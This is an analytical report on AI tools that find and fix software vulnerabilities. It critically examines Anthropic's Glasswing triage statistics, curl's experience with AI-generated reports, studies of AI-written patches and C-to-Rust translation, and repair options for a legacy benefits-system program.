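Other vendors' comparisons mainly show how easily a test can favour the company that runs it. DeepSource ranked its own tool first on 165 known flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript, with 84.5 per cent on a measure that combines detection with false alarms. OpenAI's Codex scored 77.7 and Claude Code 62.4. The Snyk study ranked the two companies' tools in the opposite order, though the OpenAI products and the scoring differed. VentureBeat reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another competitor, ran an early version of Claude Security on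 a full production codebase and judged only two of its eight findings real. Anthropic has since replaced the model, so that result is out of date.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the underlying models more than the products. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. These attacks measure skill at breaking into networks rather than at reading old code. In its cloud exercise, the institute asked a commercial coding agent to act as a security reviewer of a private repository. This was the quickest of its three methods to set up, but the exercise did not compare products.

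### When the seller also publishes the score

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn of AI-driven attacks, sell tools that search for flaws, and publish counts of the flaws they find. OpenAI promotes its tools on a page titled *The defender's window is closing*. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* warns that last year's defences are already behind, then presents Mozilla's 271 fixes as the good news. Two writers at the SANS Institute, a security training body, neither of whom had used Mythos, argue that describing a model as both powerful and too risky to release guarantees attention from security teams and investors.

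The PHP emergency showed that the danger is real. The conflict of interest matters more for the numbers, because the seller decides which flaws count as severe or fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws in Anthropic's open-source ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison. It covers open-source code, not the partners' own systems, and the May update did not specify who had rated the partners' 10,000 severe flaws.

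OpenAI's best-known figure has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and prominently displayed "500K+ Fixed findings". OpenAI's software had automatically classed those findings as fixed. People had marked a little over 70,000 as fixed, which is still a large number and a much better one to quote. Benchmark scores need the same care. Anthropic cites its model's lead on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose development it supported, and OpenAI published its own model's score on ExploitGym. Both benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, but a benefits authority is buying an audit of its code.

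Anthropic responds that it can't publish details of a flaw before users have had time to install the patch. The usual convention is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so early evidence has to consist of totals and examples. The company also points to outside testers, the independent firms that review its open-source findings, and its ledger of hashes. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, though it still runs Glasswing itself. OpenAI says benchmarks are only part of the evidence and that it is continuing to evaluate its models on real repairs.

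There is a good argument for delaying publication of a flaw's details, but it doesn't explain why the May update gave the partners' total without the number of false findings or the method for rating severity. The update gave both for Anthropic's open-source scans, and neither would help an attacker. A partner's statement about its own code is better evidence than the vendor's total, especially if the partner reports fixes, as Mozilla did.

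### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can ask for much of what the public figures leave out:

- Which model will read the code, and can a weaker one take over partway through?
- May the buyer submit each part of the system, including a closed contractor's program, a supplier's module and open-source components? The answer should be in writing and name the parts.
- Where will the code and the findings go, who can read them, and when does the vendor delete them? If a sales page and the documentation disagree, the contract should settle it.
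- Which kinds of flaw does the tool leave out or hold back, and in which programming languages has the vendor tested it?
- Which files did the model actually read, and which did a filter remove first?
- How did the tool confirm each finding, and who rated its severity?
- How much do two scans of the same code differ? The buyer can test this cheaply by running a small repository twice.
- Will the vendor allow a trial on an old version of the buyer's own software, from before some known flaws were fixed? Public benchmarks may have entered a model's training data, but a private program from 2006 almost certainly has not. If the tool misses flaws that the buyer's staff have already repaired, it will probably miss similar ones that they don't know about.

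## Sorting real flaws from false and duplicate reports

A scan gives the owner a list of candidate findings, and people must then decide which are real, which are duplicates and which are serious. Few organisations publish the results of this triage. Anthropic does for its own scans of open-source software, and its figures show in unusual detail how much triage removes. The figures exclude flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own systems.

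### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November, covers twelve months of scanning. Each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model reports counts as a candidate, and six outside security firms review some of these candidates. A firm tries to reproduce the flaw, judges whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything.

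| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
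| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched upstream | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Nearly two thirds of the reports that reached maintainers had not gone through the outside review, so the 94.2 per cent is weak evidence about those reports.

Anthropic says human review limits the whole process, but many findings also wait after review. Of the 6,009 findings the firms had judged valid, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,147 are probably duplicates of bugs already reported. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

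An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer replied. Anthropic counts a patch once the maintainer has released a fix, with or without a reply, so some of the 629 patched flaws may not be among the 3,635 acknowledged ones. Dividing the patches by all candidates gives 1.7 per cent, which is too harsh because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The 12.4 per cent figure is fairer, although some reports went out only days before the count.

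### What the 94.2 per cent covers

The firms reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. These were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that an earlier version of the rate might describe only the best candidates. The rate among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates could be much lower.

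The rate also counts duplicate reports and real bugs that the maintainer will never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic includes them because it relies on the firms for a verdict and learns the maintainer's view only later. That is sensible for measuring how often the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but an owner also wants to know how many findings are new and worth fixing.

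The rate rose from 91.4 per cent in late August to 94.2 per cent in November, and better findings can't explain all of the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August figures as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid, so the firms had rejected 432. By November, total rejections had fallen to 367, so at least 65 earlier rejections must have become valid or dropped out of the count. Firms can reasonably revise a verdict, and removing duplicates may have taken out some rejected entries, but Anthropic's notes on changes between updates don't mention the drop.

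Between late August and early November, Claude models added about 174 findings a day and the firms reviewed about 20, so the backlog of unreviewed findings grew by more than 10,000. At that rate, the firms would need more than four years to clear the November backlog, even if the scanning stopped.

### VulnCheck's criticism and the replies

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who compared severity ratings in September, examined the November figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found that since late August the number of ledger entries marked "fixed" had risen by only 15, to 217, while duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670. After seven months he could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026. He called the gap between findings and fixes "a staggering failure".

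Anthropic's count of 629 patches and Garrity's count of 217 fixes are both correct because they come from different lists. The ledger has 7,349 entries for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, and Anthropic adds details as disclosure proceeds. Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's numbers for the German site KIberblick and, in *Glasswing*, treats the 217 as the part of the 629 labeled "fixed".

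Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain the gap between the dashboard and the ledger, but Anthropic probably marks an entry as fixed only when it publishes the entry's details. In September Garrity could sort the fixed entries by project, which suggests their details were already public, because Anthropic hides a project's name until the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic does work this way, recent patches would appear on the dashboard months before they appear as fixed in the ledger. The gap has grown since May.

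| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| "Fixed", in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

According to the dashboard, maintainers released 208 fixes between 26 August and 2 November, or only about three a day. Garrity is therefore right that repair lags far behind discovery, but wrong that it almost stopped.

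Most of the jump in duplicates seems to have come from Anthropic searching its own reports and relabelling the repeats. Anthropic labels a finding "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, while a repeat of somebody else's report can end up among the 419 withdrawn entries. Garrity instead attributes the jump to outsiders finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. This does happen, and in September Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. The August ledger labelled the two earlier cases "merged", so EconoTimes considers the two categories not directly comparable. EconoTimes puts the November total at 1,654, and VulnCheck's article gives both that number and 1,670.

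Maintainers had already received many of those repeats. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, but the November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic says it lowered the total after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, and the drop is close to the number of duplicates. If duplicates account for most of the drop, about a third of the bulk reports described a bug that another report already covered, and maintainers had to work that out themselves. A model that examines a program many times can reach one faulty function by several routes and report each as a separate flaw. Someone has to group such findings by cause before they go to the people who fix them.

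The 442 CVEs are a poor measure of the programme's effect. Cornelißen notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without any public record. Some maintainers also release fixes without publishing an advisory. A single finding can have more than one identifier, as with a flaw in the remote desktop program FreeRDP that has two CVE IDs. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230 CVE records, fewer than Garrity's total, because Garrity also searches sources such as changes to the Linux kernel.

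The press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) wrongly describes the 5,276 ledger entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, real vulnerabilities. At most 1,862 of those reported had passed the outside review, so the description greatly overstates Anthropic's results.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. This complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because the ledger's hashes don't show that a finding is real.

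Cornelißen offers a small programme as a contrast. KIberblick's own AI-assisted search reported 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, and its staff check every finding and attach evidence before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 96 of the 120 (80 per cent), which is a much better use of their time. The comparison doesn't prove that checking alone made the difference, because Cornelißen is describing KIberblick's own service and the projects may have been easier to repair.

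### OSS Scanner and reports that nobody has checked

Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by offering to send open-source projects vulnerability reports that no person has read beforehand. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced the service, OSS Scanner, on 8 October. A project's core maintainers apply to join, and Anthropic then scans the code periodically for free and emails them the reports. Reports explain the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and sometimes how to fix it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, observes that this solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have.

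Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the scanning service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), maintainers can specify what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. They can also pause the reports or leave, and an unchecked report doesn't start the usual 90-day disclosure period.

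Before the launch, penetration testers (people who attack systems with permission) assessed 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical, across 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid. The dashboard's definition counts duplicates as true positives, which gives a rate of 99 per cent. The share of findings that would have told maintainers something new and worth reporting was 88 per cent.

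Some maintainers are pleased with the AI reports they receive. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, as calling the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling." Arapov now rates Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. An attached exploit helps most, because an engineer can verify the flaw at once.

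### How curl judged 45 reports

Curl's maintainers joined OSS Scanner at the end of October, and on 5 November they received a single email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner rated one of them medium and 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. Stenberg filed the 45 individually on curl's public issue tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team.

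The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg's final count replaces the unfinished tally Garrity cited, which covered 34 reports, with 19 rejected and six confirmed.

The model identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases in this batch (91 per cent), which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. The maintainers judged only five of those problems, or 11 per cent of the batch, to be vulnerabilities. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

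The result does not contradict the pilot, because the testers there assessed findings rated high or critical, while curl received only medium and low ones. Curl is also unusually well tested, so few serious flaws may remain for a scanner to find. The project had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Ordinary bugs made up about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026, compared with 80 per cent of this batch.

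Curl's first Mythos scan, in May, had a similar result. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg notes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that no person had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability. That same month, Nesbitt (2026), a developer building a tool for the open-source security project Alpha-Omega, ran a couple of AI scanners on curl and found that most of their output did not hold up when checked against curl's disclosure policy.

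False reports were a small part of the work in November, when 41 real problems also needed attention. Eleven of those were still open when Stenberg wrote. He complains that the reports are always too long, even for simple issues. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read the whole report and write the fix. Many of the bugs were theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

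### Curl's new reporting rules

By then curl had already stopped handling all suspected vulnerabilities in private, whoever reported them. Since 26 October it has asked people to post those they consider low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) blames an "avalanche" of reports and says that all the key maintainers feel overloaded. Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026 gives a count of about ten new reports a day and 13 confirmed vulnerabilities that the project had yet to publish.

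Publishing minor reports lets outsiders help judge them, suggest fixes and look for similar mistakes nearby, though it doesn't make any report quicker to assess. Previously, whenever curl announced a fix, researchers with AI tools would search it for omissions. Stenberg would like them to do this before the release. New reports are first labelled for assessment. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains that maintainers then rate each report's severity or label it as not a vulnerability, and that anyone with a convincing argument can have a verdict reconsidered.

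The drawback is that attackers can read about some flaws before a fix exists. Stenberg accepts this for flaws that are "not terrible" and notes that over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were quickly judged to be below high severity. Researchers almost never understate a flaw, so Stenberg thinks a serious one is unlikely to be posted to the public tracker by mistake.

The curl maintainers could not ignore the low-severity reports, because if they refuse to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another body may issue one. But they can reject implausible cases, and they now do so more often. Stenberg describes AI models that combine curl's options in sequences no real application would use and then report the odd result as a security flaw.

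The benefits authority should not publish unfixed flaws in its eligibility program, because there is no community of outside programmers to help fix them. It can copy the labels, the written reasons for each verdict, and the right to challenge a verdict.

### Three ratings for the same flaw

Outside firms and maintainers usually lower a flaw's severity when they re-rate it. Early in the programme, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 (62 per cent of those checked) kept a high or critical rating. In Garrity's September comparison, maintainers rated about half of the published flaws high or critical, while the model gave more than nine in ten those ratings.

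Echo compiled a smaller comparison, reported by Help Net Security, of 27 flaws that had received CVEs by late May. The model rated eight critical, 15 high, four medium and none low. The maintainers and independent scorers rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. They disagreed with the model on 14 flaws, of which the model had rated 13 too high and one, in the data-processing tool jq, too low. An owner therefore can't correct the ratings by lowering each one a step.

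The reasons for the downgrades usually lie outside the code. In Temporal Server, which coordinates tasks for other software, the model rated a flaw critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. To exploit it, an attacker would need the system's top administrator credential, and could then only read data.

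Outsiders can't easily trace such disagreements in Anthropic's ledger. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, criticised it for listing the ratings without the CVSS details behind them, such as whether an attacker needs a login. An owner needs those details because they may differ on its own system. A maintainer can say how most people run curl, but only the authority knows whether its copy is exposed to the public.

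A written threat model can prevent some of these arguments. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the Apache Software Foundation scanned its projects with Mythos 5, using each project's own account of what it defends against. The foundation reports some critical flaws and few false positives, and says maintainers did not have to deal with findings outside their threat models. It used the standard Glasswing harness and simple instructions, so the preparation may have mattered more than any special technique.

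### Signs of a badly triaged audit

The authority will probably receive its audit results as a summary and a long spreadsheet, and someone who can't read code can still spot some triage failures in them. If the summary gives one large total without saying how many findings a person reviewed, that total probably includes unconfirmed candidates. Any finding marked "confirmed" should come with the reviewer's name and the method used. For the missing identity check on the benefits site, a tester could confirm the flaw by opening one dummy claimant's file from another's account, and the authority's own staff can repeat that test.

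An audit that lists no duplicates in a large system deserves suspicion. Anthropic's ledger had almost none until the company looked for them. Several rows that point to the same function may need only one repair, so the auditor should group them under a single cause. The spreadsheet should also keep rejected findings and the reasons for rejecting them. Without that record, the authority can't tell a strict reviewer from one who approved everything, and the next scan will probably raise the same false alarms.

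If nearly every finding is rated high or critical, the auditor has probably copied the model's ratings. If many findings report intended behaviour as a flaw, such as a supervisor opening files that policy allows supervisors to open, that suggests nobody gave the auditor the service's rules.

The authority also needs to estimate how many of the unreviewed candidates are real flaws. Suppose reviewers have checked the 200 most convincing of 1,000 candidates. The authority can ask them to check 50 of the other 800, chosen at random. If 20 of the 50 prove real, the 800 probably contain about 320 real flaws, with a plausible range of roughly 210 to 430. The authority learns much more from these 50 extra reviews than from the true positive rate for the first 200.

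The last sign is that the number of confirmed, unrepaired flaws keeps growing over months, which means the authority is finding flaws faster than it can repair them. More scanning will then lengthen the list without making the site safer, and the reviewers would do more good by helping the people who write the patches.

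## Repairing old code once a flaw is confirmed

Suppose reviewers confirm a serious flaw in a small program on the benefits site. A contractor that has since closed wrote it in 2006 to read the income letters that claimants upload. The program is about 3,000 lines of C, and a malformed file can corrupt its memory and give an attacker control of the server. The repair may change only a few lines, but the authority's staff could spend weeks checking that the changes are correct.

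### Why inherited code is harder to repair

Before changing the letter reader, the staff must be able to build it, which means turning the source code into a program that runs. The contractor may not have left build instructions, and a modern compiler may reject code from 2006.

Missing build and test instructions also hold back AI. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave a coding agent 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects, with and without instructions for building and testing each project. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, the agent's patches stopped the known crash in 92 per cent of cases with the instructions and 72 per cent without. The difference is only five bugs, but missing instructions are a plausible cause because the instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, where most projects build in the same standard way.

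Once the program builds, someone has to check that the repair broke nothing else. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, points out that old codebases often lack good tests, so the code may be the only description of what the program should do. If the letter reader ignores overtime pay, nobody may know whether the authority chose that rule or the contractor made a mistake.

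Other programs may also depend on the mistake. The letter reader might always have dropped the pence, and a later programmer might have adjusted the eligibility program to allow for it. A patch that restores the pence could then push some claimants over an income limit.

A PHP function that builds a list of values between two endpoints crashed when a program gave it a number and an array. Le and colleagues describe a cautious repair that returns an error if either endpoint is not text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it breaks programs that give the function a number and a piece of text, which PHP permits. The PHP developers' own repair still allows that combination, and they added a test for it.

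### Five choices for the owner

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the code | Smallest change, and users notice nothing if it works | Needs the source, a working build and someone who can judge the result |
| Shield the system with other controls | Often takes hours and leaves the code alone | The flaw remains, and an attacker may find another way to it |
| Replace the component | Someone else maintains the new one | Old data and connected systems must fit it, and it may have flaws of its own |
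| Rewrite it in a modern language | Can remove a whole class of flaws | Costly to check, and may lose behaviour that people rely on |
| Retire it | Leaves nothing to attack or maintain | People may still need the service, and the law may require the owner to keep records |

Shielding can mean putting a page behind a login, filtering suspicious requests, or running the program in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what else it can reach. Shielding gives the owner time to choose a better repair. Wallach notes that Google's Chrome browser uses sandboxing and still has security problems, so an owner should set a date for removing the flaw itself.

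A patch makes most sense for a single flaw in code that is otherwise sound. If reviewers keep confirming the same kind of error in one program, replacing or rewriting it will probably cost less over several years. Rewriting helps most with memory errors, which Wallach says account for roughly 70 per cent of reported flaws in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. Rewriting alone would not fix the missing identity check on the benefits site, because a faithful translation would omit it too.

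Owners tend to consider retiring a program last, although no other choice ends the maintenance. Before switching it off, the staff should check the logs for anyone still using it and export any records they must keep. Afterwards they should cancel its passwords and delete the copies on other servers.

### How often AI-written patches fail

An owner who chooses to patch will probably ask a model for a first draft. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tests such drafts on six recently disclosed open-source flaws that each required changes in several places. Researchers at the company, which makes a password manager, used ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both through schemes that relax restrictions for vetted security teams. The models made 6,480 attempts under varying conditions, and some prompts deliberately included wrong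 information. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the published fix.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0 per cent removed the flaw and left everything else working. Another 20.1 per cent removed it but changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9 per cent left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. They blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in the program, where a different input might reach it.

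When the prompt contained only correct, vetted guidance, 31 per cent of patches were clean, compared with 15 per cent when it included a wrong cause or a wrong suggested fix. An audit that identifies the wrong fault can therefore lead to a worse repair as well as waste a reviewer's time.

The overall rate probably exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary flaws, since the researchers picked complex ones and misled the models in some runs. 1Password also reports criticism that its limits on cost and tools may have held the models back, and both companies have since released newer models. The full paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, concludes that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than to fix known flaws. Six difficult flaws are weak evidence for such a general claim. The paper's advice to have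 engineers who know the codebase supervise the work has better support.

Le and colleagues used a broader set of bugs and got better results. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, stopped the known crash in 90.2 per cent of cases, but 32.7 per cent of those patches failed the test that the project's developers had written for their own fix. The projects' older tests caught very little, since 94.6 per cent of all the patches passed them. Some patches that failed the developers' test may still have been safe, because a repair can close the hole but handle a nearby input differently from the developers' fix. Among Claude Sonnet 4.0's crash-stopping patches, 43.7 per cent failed the developers' test, so newer models are improving, though more slowly than their scores for stopping crashes suggest.

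Le and colleagues describe some trial runs in which the agent found the real fix on the web or in the project's history. A benchmark that allows this will overstate how well an agent can repair the letter reader, which has no published fix.

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by the DARPA contest winners Team Atlanta, explains why the team rejected patches by hand. Of 145 patches that had passed every automatic check, 55 changed or broke normal behaviour, 38 suppressed the symptom and left the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Some had more than one fault. Owners of inherited code will find changed behaviour the hardest fault to spot, because nobody wrote down the normal behaviour. The team also found that having a model choose among three agents' patches worked about as well as choosing among ten, and cost much less.

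Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested models on writing new code, not repairing old code, although it often appears beside these studies. The Hacker News, for example, cites it as evidence that AI-written patches introduce risks. Roughly 44 per cent of the tasks produced a known type of vulnerability. In the latest round, which covered 11 models and 80 tasks, the best model wrote secure code 68 per cent of the time, according to Veracode. These figures are more relevant to an owner who plans to have a model write a replacement than to one who wants a patch.

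### What CodeMender does now

Google's CodeMender began as a research project. In October 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, some in programs as large as 4.5 million lines. CodeMender also rewrote old code to remove whole classes of flaws before anyone had found a particular one. Google opened the tool to cloud customers in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* describes an added step in which a second model judges whether a patch follows the customer's rules and preserves its business logic. This step will help owners of inherited code less, because a model can't check rules that nobody has written down.

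In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced on 29 July that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, would attach CodeMender patches to its reports of memory errors in C and C++ code. Google builds each patched program, confirms that the crash has stopped and runs the functional tests. It sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

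During the beta phase, Google's engineers also read every patch before a maintainer sees it. Kilian and Ingram call this review temporary. Dropping it early would be unfortunate, because the automatic checks closely resemble the ones that Team Atlanta's 145 wrong patches passed. The patches' acceptance rate would be the best evidence of whether maintainers find them useful, but the announcement doesn't give it.

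### Translating C into Rust

Patching removes one flaw at a time, whereas DARPA's TRACTOR programme tries to remove memory errors altogether by automatically translating C into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* calls for code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would write. Wallach, who manages the programme, quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Google has rewritten sensitive parts of Android in Rust over several years, which Wallach says has greatly reduced memory flaws but not eliminated them.

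TRACTOR started in June 2025 with six teams. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their tools, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes the laboratory's public collection of small test programs and larger projects. Wallach said in a 2026 talk that it was too early to name winners. According to *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a separate translation tool, the laboratory combined the teams' results on a set of 150 programs, so outsiders can't tell which team failed which program.

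Intel, one of the six teams, has published more detailed results in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), which covers 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. With expert-written tests to guide the translation, GPT-5.4 produced translations that passed all their tests for 70 projects, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 75.

They also translated a much larger program, 112,000 lines built on the code library libgit2, without using its tests. The result compiled as safe Rust, but one common command crashed at once and the model had left some functions as empty placeholders. A developer with an AI assistant then spent eight hours and about $6.50 on repairs. After that, the command gave exactly the right output on one large repository, and a standard benchmark ran without crashing. Intel paid about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces of code, or about two cents a line. Almost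 all the remaining cost of such a project would come from proving that the other commands work.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) shows how easily that proof can go wrong. Hassnain ran the original C and the translated Rust from 11 published research systems on the same inputs and compared the outputs. All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary input. One translated program printed the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes. The systems' own checks had approved 86 faulty translations, and for 81 of those, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the fault. The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests also missed many bugs planted to measure how well the tests caught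 defects.

Size is another obstacle. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) say that earlier translation methods had not been shown to work on large interpreters, which run code written in another language. PHP is an interpreter written in C, so an automatic Rust version of it seems unlikely soon.

The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, would set up an organisation to move about 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust by 2030 for around $100 million. That is about a dollar a line, a thousandth of the estimate Wallach quotes. The proposal is a funding plan and includes no translated code to evaluate. Judging by Intel's figures, the budget would easily cover the cost of the models, but judging by Hassnain's, checking the results could use up most of it.

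TRACTOR's work on tests may be its most useful product so far for owners of inherited code. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests exercised 88 per cent of the possible paths at each decision point in the code and cost $13 per library. They guided translations as well as the experts' tests did. But tests written from old code record what it does, including its mistakes, so someone who knows the service should still check the odd cases.

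### Getting the repair installed

Installing a finished patch can take more than a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Jennifer Roberts of the health research agency ARPA-H says that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch software. The article doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, so it is unclear when the count starts or how it treats patches that are never installed. Long delays are plausible in hospitals, where equipment runs around the clock and the manufacturer may have to approve any change.

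If the supplier has closed or ended support, there may be no patch to install. Owners can sometimes pay for longer support. Microsoft, for example, ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025 but sells organisations security updates for up to three more years. If an open-source component has been abandoned, the owner can hire a programmer to maintain its own copy or move to a version that others have taken over. For a closed program with no source code, the only options are usually shielding, replacement and retirement, unless the owner can get the source through an escrow clause in the contract.

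It is unclear whether the larger patch releases of 2026 have sped up installation or slowed it. The PHP emergency showed that organisations can install a patch overnight when officials tell them to. Routine patches may have gone in more slowly, since the same few people have to test each one. Many organisations were already behind, and Veracode reports that 82 per cent carry security debt, its term for flaws left unfixed for more than a year. Delay is also becoming more dangerous. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, and Anthropic has shown that models can turn a released patch into a working attack.

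An owner who can't install every fix at once should start with flaws that attackers already use, then move to severe ones in anything a stranger can reach. Severity alone is not enough to set the order. Of the 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or its partners that Garrity examined, 180 were rated critical or high, and attackers are known to have used two. According to The Hacker News, those two were in a web publishing system and a file server, both kinds of program that people often connect to the internet. The authority's copy of curl, which contacts only the tax office, can probably wait a little longer than its public pages.

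### Working through the letter reader

The authority's staff should first shield the flawed code, whatever they decide later. They can close the upload page that afternoon and ask claimants to send their letters by post. Within a few days, they could move the software that reads the letters to a separate machine that can't reach the claimants' database, then reopen the page.

The authority next needs to find out how many people still need the program. Most income records now arrive from the tax office, so uploads may come mainly from the self-employed. If the logs show 40 letters a month, caseworkers could type in the figures in just over three hours, at five minutes a letter, and retiring the program would clearly be the best choice. With 4,000 letters a month, the same work would take more than 330 hours, so the authority would need to repair the program or find another.

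To patch it, the staff would first rebuild the program from source without changing anything, then run the old and rebuilt versions on several hundred past letters. If the results differ, the source they hold may not match the program on the server, and they need to find out why before going further. They can then ask several models for a patch, giving each the tester's confirmed diagnosis. A programmer picks one, runs the past letters again and shows any changed amounts to a caseworker. Finally, the tester tries the malicious file and variations on it.

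The patch would fix this flaw, but a 20-year-old C program that reads files from strangers probably has others. Wallach argues that hand-written code of this kind causes most recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++, and would make rewriting it a top priority. At 3,000 lines, the letter reader is about as long as the largest projects in Intel's successful tests, and translating it to Rust would cost about $70 at Intel's price. The authority's staff would not have written the new program, though, and might be unable to maintain it.

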